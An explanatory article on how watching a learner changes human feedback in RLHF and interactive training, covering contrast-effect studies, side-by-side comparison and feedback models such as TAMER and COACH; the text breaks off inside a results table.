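# How watching a learner act changes the feedback its human teachers give

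## What a teacher sees, and three things that seeing can change

Learning from human feedback is a way of training AI systems using people's judgements of good behaviour instead of a formula fixed in advance. Developers use it when nobody can write the formula, since it is hard to specify in code what makes a summary good or a household robot considerate. The system being trained is the learner, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). The people are its teachers. They may score the learner's actions, pick the better of two answers, correct a mistake, demonstrate the task, or red-team the learner, which means attacking it on purpose to expose its weak points. Feedback is anything they convey about how the learner should behave. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*,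 surveyed 141 papers and sorted teachers' intentions into evaluating, instructing and describing, plus a category for signals that nobody meant as teaching, such as a grimace.

Teachers usually see some of the learner's behavior, and what they see can change what they teach. The learner acts according to its policy, which gives the current probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each situation s. For a robot, the situation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheels. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word fragment or, on a coarser view, the whole answer. A single answer is only one sample from the policy, so a teacher who has read one answer knows little about the policy. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a learner that a teacher watched last month may behave differently today.

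### One round of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model on people's judgements, then uses that model's scores to train the learner. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of today's "post-training", which turns a model that merely continues text into a usable assistant. The other main parts are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

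An early OpenAI system shows the steps clearly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Their models were small by present standards, but the sequence is still the textbook one. The initial policy was a model that had learned to predict text and then to imitate summaries written by people. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the post's author, and sent pairs of summaries to hired labellers, who chose the better of the two.

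Labellers cannot judge every practice attempt of a learner that makes millions of them. The team therefore trained a reward model, a model that predicts human judgements. It gives each summary a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the labellers' choices under this rule:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either option. If A leads by one point, the labeller prefers A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%.

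Reinforcement learning then takes over. The learner writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The quantity that the algorithm maximises, for a post x and a summary y, includes a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy π₀:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The constant β sets the weight of the penalty for drift. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the learner from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters here because a reward model learns only from behaviour that somebody judged, and its scores become less reliable as the learner moves away from that behaviour.

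The team can now collect comparisons on the new policy's summaries and repeat the cycle, which is called a round. Real projects are less tidy. Stiennon and colleagues kept changing their procedures as labels accumulated. In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times within a single training run while labellers kept working.

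### Where the judged behaviour comes from

On-policy data is feedback on behaviour that the learner's current policy produced. Off-policy data is feedback on behaviour from any other source, such as an older version of the learner, another model or a person. The Reddit comparisons mixed the two, sometimes within one pair. On-policy data becomes off-policy once training has changed the learner.

The terms come from reinforcement learning, where they classify algorithms. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call an algorithm on-policy if it trains only on recently generated behaviour, and off-policy if it can also reuse older behaviour. On-policy training is usually steadier, while off-policy training gets more out of each piece of data. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, writes that language-model developers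 use the term more loosely, counting data as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models. Strictly fresh data would be hard to get anyway, because vendors deliver human judgements in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the developer may have trained a newer version by the time a batch arrives. Many developers now also use AI models as judges, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

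RLHF involves two streams of data, so terms like "on-policy" are easy to misread. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the learner's fresh outputs, so with the usual algorithms this stream is on-policy. The human judgements used to train the reward model can be much older. In one variant, Ziegler and colleagues collected every label on the original model's output and then trained the learner with their usual on-policy algorithm, so the optimisation was on-policy but the human data was not. Only the human data shows what the teachers saw. The usual argument for keeping that data fresh is that judgements on behaviour the learner never produces are largely wasted.

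### How much the teacher sees

The source of the behaviour does not determine how well the teacher could see the learner. At one extreme, the teacher does not see the learner at all. A person who writes model answers, or drives a car while a computer records the steering, shows what to do without knowing what the learner would have done. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes standard imitation learning as a person performing the task and the learner's program storing the record for later use.

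A fixed recording shows the teacher a little more. The teacher judges earlier behaviour, perhaps from the learner's first version or from a pool of unrelated models, as in many public datasets. The recording doesn't change as the learner improves.

Samples from the current version show how the learner behaves now, but only a small part of that behavior. In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, people compared pairs of clips that the training program had picked. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people needed to judge as little as 1% of what the learner did.

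Watching a learner act live gives the teacher a continuous view and the chance to step in, but it also creates timing problems. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, and the robot makes about 6 to 24 more decisions in that time, so the training program applies each feedback signal to an earlier moment. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a labeller who chats with it, chooses between two replies at each turn, and continues from the chosen one.

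A teacher sees the most when they watch the learner act live and know its history. If they have sat through earlier sessions, or heard about them, they can compare an action with the learner's habits. Even this teacher does not see the policy itself. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this would require looking inside the learner, so in practice the trainer estimates the policy from the actions. Two people watching the same screen may therefore understand the learner differently. This view is not sharply separate from the more limited ones, since a labeller who has read three hundred summaries from one version has learned some of its history.

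### Three effects of watching

A hypothetical example shows what watching can change. A reviewer at a town council trains an assistant that summarises the minutes of meetings. In January the assistant makes up facts, such as a vote that never took place or a sum of money that nobody proposed. By April, after several rounds of training, its summaries are accurate but full of repeated words and sentences in the wrong order.

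Watching changes which cases receive feedback. The reviewer reads fifty summaries a week. In January, thirty of them contain something the assistant made up, and she marks each one. In April perhaps one does, and nearly all her remarks concern style. Her feedback data shifts from mostly covering truth to mostly covering prose because the assistant's output has changed, not because she decided to change the subject.

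How much her attention adds to this depends on who picks the cases. Metz and colleagues distinguish reactive feedback, which the system requests, from proactive feedback, which the person gives when they choose. A teacher who chooses when to comment also leaves things out, and people differ in what they leave out. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2016 in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, others focused on punishment, and some hardly responded. The reviewer's silence could mean that she approves, or that she saw a fault and did not think it worth mentioning.

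Watching can also change what feedback the same case gets. Suppose the assistant writes the same summary in January and in April, with every fact right but the prose awkward. In January the reviewer is relieved to find nothing invented and gives it six out of seven. By April accuracy has become normal, and she gives it three. Feedback is called policy-dependent when it changes with what the learner usually does, even though the action and the situation stay the same. Experiments with human trainers have found such shifts. Whether anyone notices them may depend on the form the reviewer fills in. In one evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on separate seven-point scales. On such a form, the reviewer's accuracy mark might hold steady while her overall mark fell.

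A falling mark is weak evidence by itself, though. Kaufmann and colleagues list other reasons why answers drift over a series of judgements: fatigue, growing familiarity with the task, preferences that form along the way, and the influence of items seen earlier. To isolate the effect of the learner's habits, one would have to show the same summary to reviewers who differ only in what they believe about the assistant.

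Finally, watching changes where the teacher looks, what she tests and when she stops. In January the reviewer decides to check every figure against the minutes, and she asks for summaries of budget meetings because they contain many numbers. In April she stops checking figures, reads for style, and begins to wonder whether the assistant is ready for use. Such habits can shape the learner in turn. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers took copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that this shortcut was part of the reason. The reviewer's April habits create a different risk: if the one false figure left in that month's summaries is plausible, she may miss it because she has stopped checking. Stiennon and colleagues described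 the facts that summarisers made up in 2020 as easy to spot, but expected stronger systems to make subtler mistakes.

Her choice of what to test affects which cases she sees, since asking for budget meetings gets her many budget summaries. It is still useful to separate the effects because they need different remedies. A new sampling rule can bring back neglected cases without making her marks more consistent, and a stricter marking scheme doesn't bring back the tests she has stopped running.

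Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a notation with room for all this. The usual model of data collection draws an example x from the policy and treats the feedback y as a function of the person, the example and some random noise. Their replacement, slightly simplified, is:

x ~ s(π, H₁, c₁)  and  y = f(v(π, x), H₂, c₂)

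Here s is the process that picks the example. It can involve a person H₁ in a context c₁, and it can ignore the learner's policy π altogether. The function v gives what H₂, the person judging, sees. She may see less than the whole output, such as a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, or more, if she has tools for inspecting the model's workings. She judges in a context c₂, which includes the reviewer's memory of January's inventions. Which cases get feedback depends on s, and the feedback each one gets depends on f. What she does next has no symbol of its own, but it enters when one round's experience changes c₁ for the next.

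### Fresh data and shifting standards

On-policy data and policy-dependent feedback often occur together, because people who judge the current learner tend to get to know it, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the council sends the assistant's April summaries to an outsider who has never used it. The council mixes them with summaries by clerks, hides who wrote each one, and asks only whether each figure matches the minutes. The outsider's judgements of the assistant's summaries are on-policy, but they would be the same whatever the assistant usually did.

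Ordinary comparisons partly achieve this. Kaufmann and colleagues note that an absolute rating generally uses the learner's policy as an unstated baseline, whereas a comparison shows the labeller its baseline, the other answer, which the designers can control. But the reviewer's preferences can still shift. Given one summary that is accurate but clumsy and another that is fluent but slightly wrong, she might choose the accurate one in January and the fluent one in April, depending on which fault had recently bothered her more.

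In the reverse case, the data is off-policy but the feedback still depends on the assistant's policy. In April a trainee writes a summary by hand, accurate but awkward, as possible training material for the assistant. The reviewer marks it down because the assistant already gets its facts right and she now wants it to learn better prose. In January she would have welcomed the same summary for its accuracy. Something similar happened in an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues with a virtual dog. The researchers had scripted every move, so the step that people rated did not come from a learning policy, but the ratings still varied with how the dog had behaved before.

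## Whether the same action is rated differently once the learner's habits are known

Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this could be because feedback depends on the learner's policy or because the trainers are tired, so a proper test has to keep the action the same while varying the learner's history.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan's team did this with a script. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight over the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, going left, then up, then to the goal. Good dogs took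 the shortest route that avoided the green squares.

After every step, the person set a slider marked with responses including praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with zero for doing nothing. Each person watched three walks, and on the first two the dog's behavior matched its label. On the last, every dog took the "alright" route, so everyone rated the same first step.

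| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog used to trample the green (the "bad" group) and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed clearly from the "alright" and "good" groups (both p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that people rewarded formerly bad dogs. The mean for those dogs was only just above zero on a one-sided test, and it was well below the median because some people punished the step anyway. The paper doesn't report the number of participants.

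A recent review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), interprets the experiment as evidence that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence. The ratings of formerly bad dogs fit that interpretation, but the rest of the table fits less well. If people rated only change, the alright dog, which had not changed, should have scored about zero, and the good dog, which had got worse, should have scored lowest. Instead, the alright dog scored lowest, though the gap could be due to chance. Perhaps people lost patience with a dog that was starting the same detour for the third time.

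The dog's history may have changed what people expected it to do next, as well as the standard they applied. A single step is good or bad mostly because of where it leads, and people could only guess that from the dog's past. Someone who had watched the alright dog knew that a detour was coming, while someone whose dog had just avoided the green for the first time could hope for better.

No one rated the step without a history, so the experiment can't show whether a bad past raised the rating or the other pasts lowered it. In research on how people rate other people's work, Kravitz and Balzer (1992) had already criticised the standard design for such studies in *Context effects in performance appraisal*. In their own experiment, one group rated an average lecture without having rated any others.

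### Atari games after weak or strong play

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, included a baseline. They ran six randomised trials with 900 Mechanical Turk workers, 150 in each. Participants watched recordings of programs playing an Atari video game and rated each recording on a five-point scale from "terrible" to "excellent". Each recording showed one complete game, so the ratings applied to a whole performance rather than a single move.

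The researchers compared ratings of a clip of mid-skill play, which scored about half the best attainable score. One group first watched and rated a beginner that scored about 10% of the maximum, and another group first watched an expert. A control group saw mid-skill play twice, and its first rating was the baseline. The researchers hid the game score from everyone. After they excluded people who failed questions about the task, each group had 31 to 41 participants.

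In Pong, Breakout and Beam Rider, people who had just seen a beginner rated mid-skill play higher than the control group did, and people who had just seen an expert rated it lower. Psychologists call this shift in judgement away from whatever the judge has just seen a contrast effect. The effect was moderate in size. The reported test statistics imply that a random person from the beginner group would give a higher rating than a random person from the control group 66 to 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A random person from the control group would give a higher rating than one from the expert group 63 to 66% of the time.

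The baseline was a first rating and the others were second ratings, so position in the series might also have affected the scores. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach, 2014) reports that judges are less generous to good performances and less harsh on poor ones at the start of a series than at the end. But that effect should move every second rating of the same clip in the same direction, and these ratings rose after a beginner and fell after an expert.

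In further checks using Pong, Ramesh's team showed people the score. Seeing a beginner first still raised the ratings that followed, but the drop after seeing an expert was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both shifts appeared again when the target clip came from a player 60% of the way through training. With a player 80% of the way through, the groups no longer differed overall. The researchers suspect that people could hardly tell this player from the expert. That would explain why the expert clip had little effect, but not why the result for the beginner clip was borderline (p = 0.054), since the beginner was still plainly worse.

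The same paper reports that contrast effects cut a learner's performance by up to 98%, but that figure comes from a simulation without human raters. Ramesh and colleagues multiplied the game's own reward by a factor that started at 1 and shrank as the learner's best score rose. When the factor shrank exponentially, the average score in Breakout fell from 24.2 to 0.3 or 0.4. But a single, milder reduction in the factor halfway through training did better than the undistorted reward in all four simulated games, and reached 40.9 in Breakout. The damage depends on how fast the factor shrinks, and nobody had fitted that rate to the human ratings. The simulation suggests how much harm a steadily harsher teacher could do, but it does not measure what the 900 participants would have done.

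### Teachers and critics

Unlike someone reviewing a finished recording, a dog trainer has a reason to praise progress, since praise may bring more of it. If people shift their ratings to steer the learner, those ratings should depend on whether they think they are teaching.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) varied whether people believed a program was learning from their feedback. In the study, 57 students watched a program play Tetris and pressed keys to give positive or negative feedback on where it put each piece. The program learned to predict this feedback and chose the placement it predicted would get the best feedback. The researchers told 27 students that the program was learning from them. They told the other 30 to critique a recording of a program learning, although the program was in fact learning from these students too.

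Before the experiment, some of the researchers expected people who knew they were teaching to make less effort once the program played decently, while others expected them to pay closer attention. The team found no significant difference in how often people gave feedback or in how many lines the trained program cleared. To check whether the groups were alike or the experiment was too small to show a difference, they calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results for the program's performance were 4.28 times as likely under no difference as under a standard spread of possible differences, and the results for feedback frequency were 4.67 times as likely. Researchers commonly count a Bayes factor above 3 as substantial evidence.

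This says little about policy-dependent feedback, because both groups had the same view of the learner. The critics also watched a program that got better as they went along, and they could have raised their standards just as the teachers could. Knox and colleagues did not compare ratings of the same placement at different stages of training either. A change in people's marks could have gone unnoticed if the program learned equally well from both kinds, and the researchers themselves leave open that it was robust to such differences. The instructions may have made the groups more alike as well. They asked for a key press when the program had made a good or a bad move, wording that invites a verdict on the move whether or not anyone is learning. (The team changed it for a second experiment, on what makes people respond more often.)

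### Information about progress, or a perceptual bias

MacGlashan's team treats a shift like the one in the dog experiment as useful information. They take a high mark for a mediocre step to mean "better than you usually do", which a learner that knows its own habits can use. Their learning algorithm, COACH, depends on this interpretation. Ramesh's team treats the shift as a cognitive bias, similar to the way a grey patch looks darker next to a white one.

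Showing raters a different agent's bad behaviour first could help distinguish whether their ratings reflect the learner's progress or a contrast effect. If they reflect progress, the other agent's failures should make no difference, because the learner itself has not improved. A contrast effect should shift the ratings whichever agent behaved badly.

The dog experiment can't separate them, because people knew it was the same dog throughout. The Atari experiments may not separate them either. The paper describes people who watched "an agent" of one skill level and then the target video, but Ramesh and colleagues do not report whether they told participants that the clips showed two players or one player at two stages of training. Some participants may well have assumed that they were watching one program improve or get worse.

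The Atari results also have a more innocent explanation. Someone who has never seen Beam Rider learns from the expert clip what good play looks like, so their lower rating of the mid-skill player may be better informed than the control group's. In Breakout, the control group gave mid-skill play an average of 4.06 out of 5 on first sight, not far below the 4.50 that another group gave the expert. A viewer who has seen the expert has good reason to rate the mid-skill player lower. The study calls the control group's ratings "ground truth", but those viewers had very little basis for judging.

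Older research on how people rate others helps here because the people being rated were clearly different individuals. Bravo and Kravitz (1996), in *Context effects in performance appraisals*, gave 207 students written scenes about three instructors. The students' ratings of an average third instructor shifted away from the quality of the first two. This shift can't have been a message about progress, since no instructor had made any. Bad predecessors also had a larger effect than good ones, somewhat like the dog experiment, where only the bad history stood out. Experience doesn't seem to reduce the effect of earlier performances much. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), an online experiment with 61 clinicians, earlier performances shifted both the scores and the written comments that the clinicians gave to later ones.

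The timing of the rating also matters. *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985) describes contrast effects in ratings of videotaped lectures. When 71 other people watched the same tapes but rated the last one from memory a day later, the effect was weak and no longer significant. *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* reports a related experiment with 183 people, in which delayed ratings of an average lecture moved towards the lectures that came after it, the opposite of contrast. Teachers may therefore exaggerate the differences between answers when they mark each one immediately, but understate them when they write up the week from memory.

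Contrast, or people still working out how to use the rating scale, can produce shifts like these without any judgement of progress, so bias is the safer default explanation for the Atari results. I think the question is open for the dog, since people had good reason to think it had improved and may have meant to tell it so. The obvious test would be to show everyone the same clips, but tell half the people that the earlier clips came from the same learner and the other half that they came from a different one. Any extra shift in the first group's ratings would be information about the learner.

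Some teachers may show smaller shifts than these. *A Theory of Contrast Effects in Performance Appraisal and Social Cognitive Judgments* (2014) proposes that contrast is most likely when the thing being judged is average and unfamiliar and follows a run of uniform, poor examples. The "bad" dog condition closely fits this description. A teacher who knows the task well and sees a mixture of good and bad work may give much steadier ratings.

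Distinguishing bias from information matters most when labellers judge several models in one sitting. An algorithm that treats a high mark as evidence of improvement will be wrong whenever the mark was high only because the previous answer, from another model, was terrible. When labellers judge a single learner, bias and information often shift the marks in the same direction, so confusing them does less harm.

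### Side-by-side comparison

Ratings of text show similar problems. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. Ratings of chatbot answers can vary a lot even without such a run. In a public dataset, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. The paper recommends checking for order effects but tests only time and wording. Because ratings are this noisy, a study of how a learner's habits affect them needs many raters and randomly assigned histories.

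Comparing answers side by side ought to help. Suppose a person's rating of an answer is its quality q minus a standard b that depends on what they have seen lately. If they judge answers A and B on the same occasion, the standard cancels out:

[q(A) − b] − [q(B) − b] = q(A) − q(B)

A person comparing answers A and B may be strict one day and lenient the next, but still prefer A. This works only if they hold both answers to the same standard, which they may not do. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, either one translation at a time or two side by side. They measured how consistently a translator marked the same error when it occurred in both translations. With side-by-side viewing, consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from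 45% to 79% for English to German. Some of the gain carried over to translations that were never shown together, so comparing also seems to have made the translators' standards more consistent in general.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a translation gets a lower score when it appears beside a better one. Professional translators scored Japanese translations from nine AI systems and one human from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on each screen. Each system appeared next to different neighbours, and a strong neighbour lowered its score by about half a point on average, while the best and worst systems were 16 to 22 points apart. Showing three translations per screen worked best, cutting the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and bringing different translators' scores for the same text closer together.

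Half a point is tiny beside the Atari results, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to comparison. These translators were professionals who had the source text and a written description of each band of scores, and they could go back and change earlier marks. Their absolute scores also shifted, averaging about 73 across the ten systems when a translation appeared alone and between 77 and 80 when it appeared alongside others, though the ranking changed little. A team that switched from single to side-by-side scoring halfway through a project might mistake that increase for progress.

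A teacher watching a robot or a game live can't easily be shown pairs of behaviours to compare. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, tried to get some of the benefit of comparisons from ordinary ratings. They used recordings of 50 people who had each scored learning programs moment by moment in three simple games, and found that similar behaviour often got very different scores at different times. They suspect that people first reward a program for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal, though fatigue and lapses of attention could also explain the inconsistency. They therefore compared only scores given within the same five seconds, assuming that a person's standard barely changes in that time, and treated near-equal scores as ties. This can correct for a drifting standard but not for careless ratings. With scores from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the method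 trained better programs than the raw scores did in all three games. With scores from all 50, it did slightly worse than the raw scores in one game.

Using an AI judge for the comparison doesn't reliably remove order effects. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model favoured whichever text came second in all three of its choice tasks, another had almost no order bias, and a third favoured the first text in some tasks and the second in others.

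The algebra above also treats quality as a single number, so it does not cover a change of priorities like that of the council reviewer, who might prefer the accurate summary in January and the fluent one in April. Measuring such a change would require people to compare the same pair of answers after seeing different histories of the same learner, and none of these studies did that. If part of the shift is information about progress, comparing two new answers loses that information. A developer who wants to keep it can ask people to compare one of the learner's old answers with a new one.

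## Reading feedback as a comment on the current policy

When a learner's marks fall, its work may have got worse or its teacher may now expect more. The training algorithm receives only a number f after the learner takes action a in situation s, and designers have made three different assumptions about what that number means. They have treated it as a reward, which the learner should collect as much of as it can, as a fixed label for the quality of the action in that situation, or as an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the action was than the current policy's average in that situation.

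### Feedback as a reward to maximise

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards, weighting a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally.

Suppose an owner praises a dog for every step along the path to the house and scolds it for stepping on the flower bed. A dog that maximises total reward can walk to the door, go back through the flowers and earn all the praise again. If the praise outweighs the scolding, it earns the most reward by never going inside. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

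Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people create such loops. They asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs, each of which made a single move in a small garden, and coded the responses from −1 to 1. Around one six-step loop, 36 of the 39 people gave feedback with a positive total, and the average total was +1.20. 92% thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most did not assume that dogs were indifferent to such a sequence. Only one person gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising learner.

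Seventeen people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another seventeen praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a reward-maximising dog could keep earning praise by walking back and forth. The researchers concluded that most people use praise to tell the learner something about its action, and do not expect the learner to try to collect as much praise as possible. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later developed the same contrast in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

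The loops hurt performance when a program exploits them. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that 45 of 46 people who had trained programs in earlier studies gave more positive than negative feedback in total. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than the teacher ever gives for reaching the goal. Using models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, Knox and Stone then had a program maximise the predicted feedback at different values of γ. The predicted feedback went up as the driving got worse, and performance was the worst possible with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99.

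Those 19 people had been training a learner that considered only immediate feedback, and Knox and Stone suspected that trainers adapt to the algorithm they are training. Someone who watched a far-sighted learner going round in circles might start punishing it for circling.

### Feedback as a fixed label

One way to stop the loops is to set γ to 0. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did this in TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They reasoned that an attentive person has already considered where an action will lead before judging it, so the learner has no need to add up later feedback as well. TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback on each action in each situation, in a cycle of four steps:

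1. The program collects the feedback h that the person has given since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action that the person was judging.
3. It adjusts Ĥ to make that error smaller.
4. It takes whichever action now has the highest predicted feedback.

The program skips the adjustment when h is zero because the person may have looked away, or may have been satisfied and stopped training. Knox and Stone already suspected, but had not tested, that people raise their standards as a learner improves. They recommended learning methods that can track a target that changes over time. But such a method still treats the newest label as the better estimate of how good the action is. It cannot represent a teacher who thinks as highly of the action as before but sees less need to praise it.

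Lambert counts TAMER among the first approaches that resembled modern RLHF. The two are similar because RLHF's reward model also scores a response regardless of what the learner usually does. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, there is no later feedback to collect by looping, so maximising reward is the same as choosing the answer with the best label. That label may still depend on the learner's policy.

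### Feedback as an advantage

The third assumption needs two quantities from reinforcement learning. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows its current policy from the start, which makes it the average of the Q values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action:

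V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a model of human feedback because it reproduces three habits that animal trainers learn. One is differential feedback, which means praising or punishing more strongly when the change in behaviour is larger. The advantage reproduces this habit because it is the size of that change.

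Another is diminishing returns, in which teachers gradually praise good behaviour less as it becomes routine. As the learner adopts action a, π(a | s) approaches 1 and the weights of the other actions in the average approach zero. V(s) therefore approaches Q(s, a), and the advantage approaches zero.

In policy shaping, the remaining habit, teachers praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement on the learner's current behavior and punish it once the learner can do better. The advantage of such an action is positive while V(s) is below the action's Q value and turns negative when V(s) rises above it.

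Suppose a learner can choose among three actions worth 0, 6 and 10. Each action ends the task, so its value doesn't depend on what the learner does next.

| What the learner always does | V | Feedback on worst action (0) | Feedback on middle action (6) | Feedback on best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Middle action | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Best action | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

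The middle action earns +6 from a teacher whose learner always takes the worst action and −4 from a teacher whose learner always takes the best. Feedback changes gradually between these extremes. If the learner takes the best action with probability p and the worst action otherwise, V is 10p. Praise for the best action is then 10(1 − p), and feedback on the middle action is 6 − 10p, which is negative when p is above 0.6.

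A learner that treats these numbers as fixed labels can get worse. Say it starts out always taking the worst action, tries each of the others once, and receives +6 for the middle one and +10 for the best. It switches to the best action, and the teacher, seeing that it has settled, gives 0 the next four times. If the learner averages its labels, one 10 and four zeros give the best action a value of 2. The learner then returns to the middle action, which it still values at 6, even though the teacher hasn't changed her mind about which action is best.

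The relapse can be temporary. The teacher gives the middle action −4, its average falls to 1, and the learner returns to the best action. Six more zeros pull the best action's average below 1 and cause another relapse. The next −4 takes the middle action's average below zero, and the best action's average can never fall that far. This is a nuisance with three actions in one situation, but a robot that faces thousands of situations might need the same correction in many of them.

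The 2009 version of TAMER would avoid this particular problem because it ignores zeros, but praise that fades slowly can still mislead it. As p rises from 0 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, praise for the best action falls from 10 to 4, 2 and 1. The average is 4.25, again less than 6.

### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on the advantage model. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the person's feedback.

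Write θ for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy. The learner draws an action from its policy, the teacher gives feedback f, and the algorithm changes θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here ∇π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback has no effect. Dividing by π(a | s) gives more weight to rare actions, which compensates for how seldom they come up. In the three-action example, the four zeros would leave a COACH learner's policy as it was after the +10.

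The algorithm reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback on each action has the form

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action. Setting v(s) equal to V(s) gives the advantage, but a teacher who reported Q itself would also qualify. The reason is that a constant added to the feedback on every action in a situation cancels out on average:

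Σₐ π(a | s) · v(s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s) = v(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s) · ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A teacher can therefore be too harsh or too generous about every action in a situation, as long as the differences between her marks are right.

Live teaching needs the correction for the teacher's reaction time used with the TurtleBot, as well as an eligibility trace. The trace is a running record of recent actions in which older ones fade by a factor λ at each step, so one button press can credit a whole sequence.

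### Simulated teachers and a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared algorithms on a simulated grid, where the learner had to reach a goal while avoiding a row of bad cells. They wrote programs to play the teacher and ran each pairing of algorithm and teacher 99 times. They used Q-learning, a standard method that maximises long-term reward, to represent the assumption that feedback is a reward.

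| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on bad cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Labels: +1 for each correct action, +5 at the goal, −1 on bad cells | Failed, because of positive cycles | Did slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage over the current policy | 14% of runs still poor after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved in 100 attempts | Learned best |

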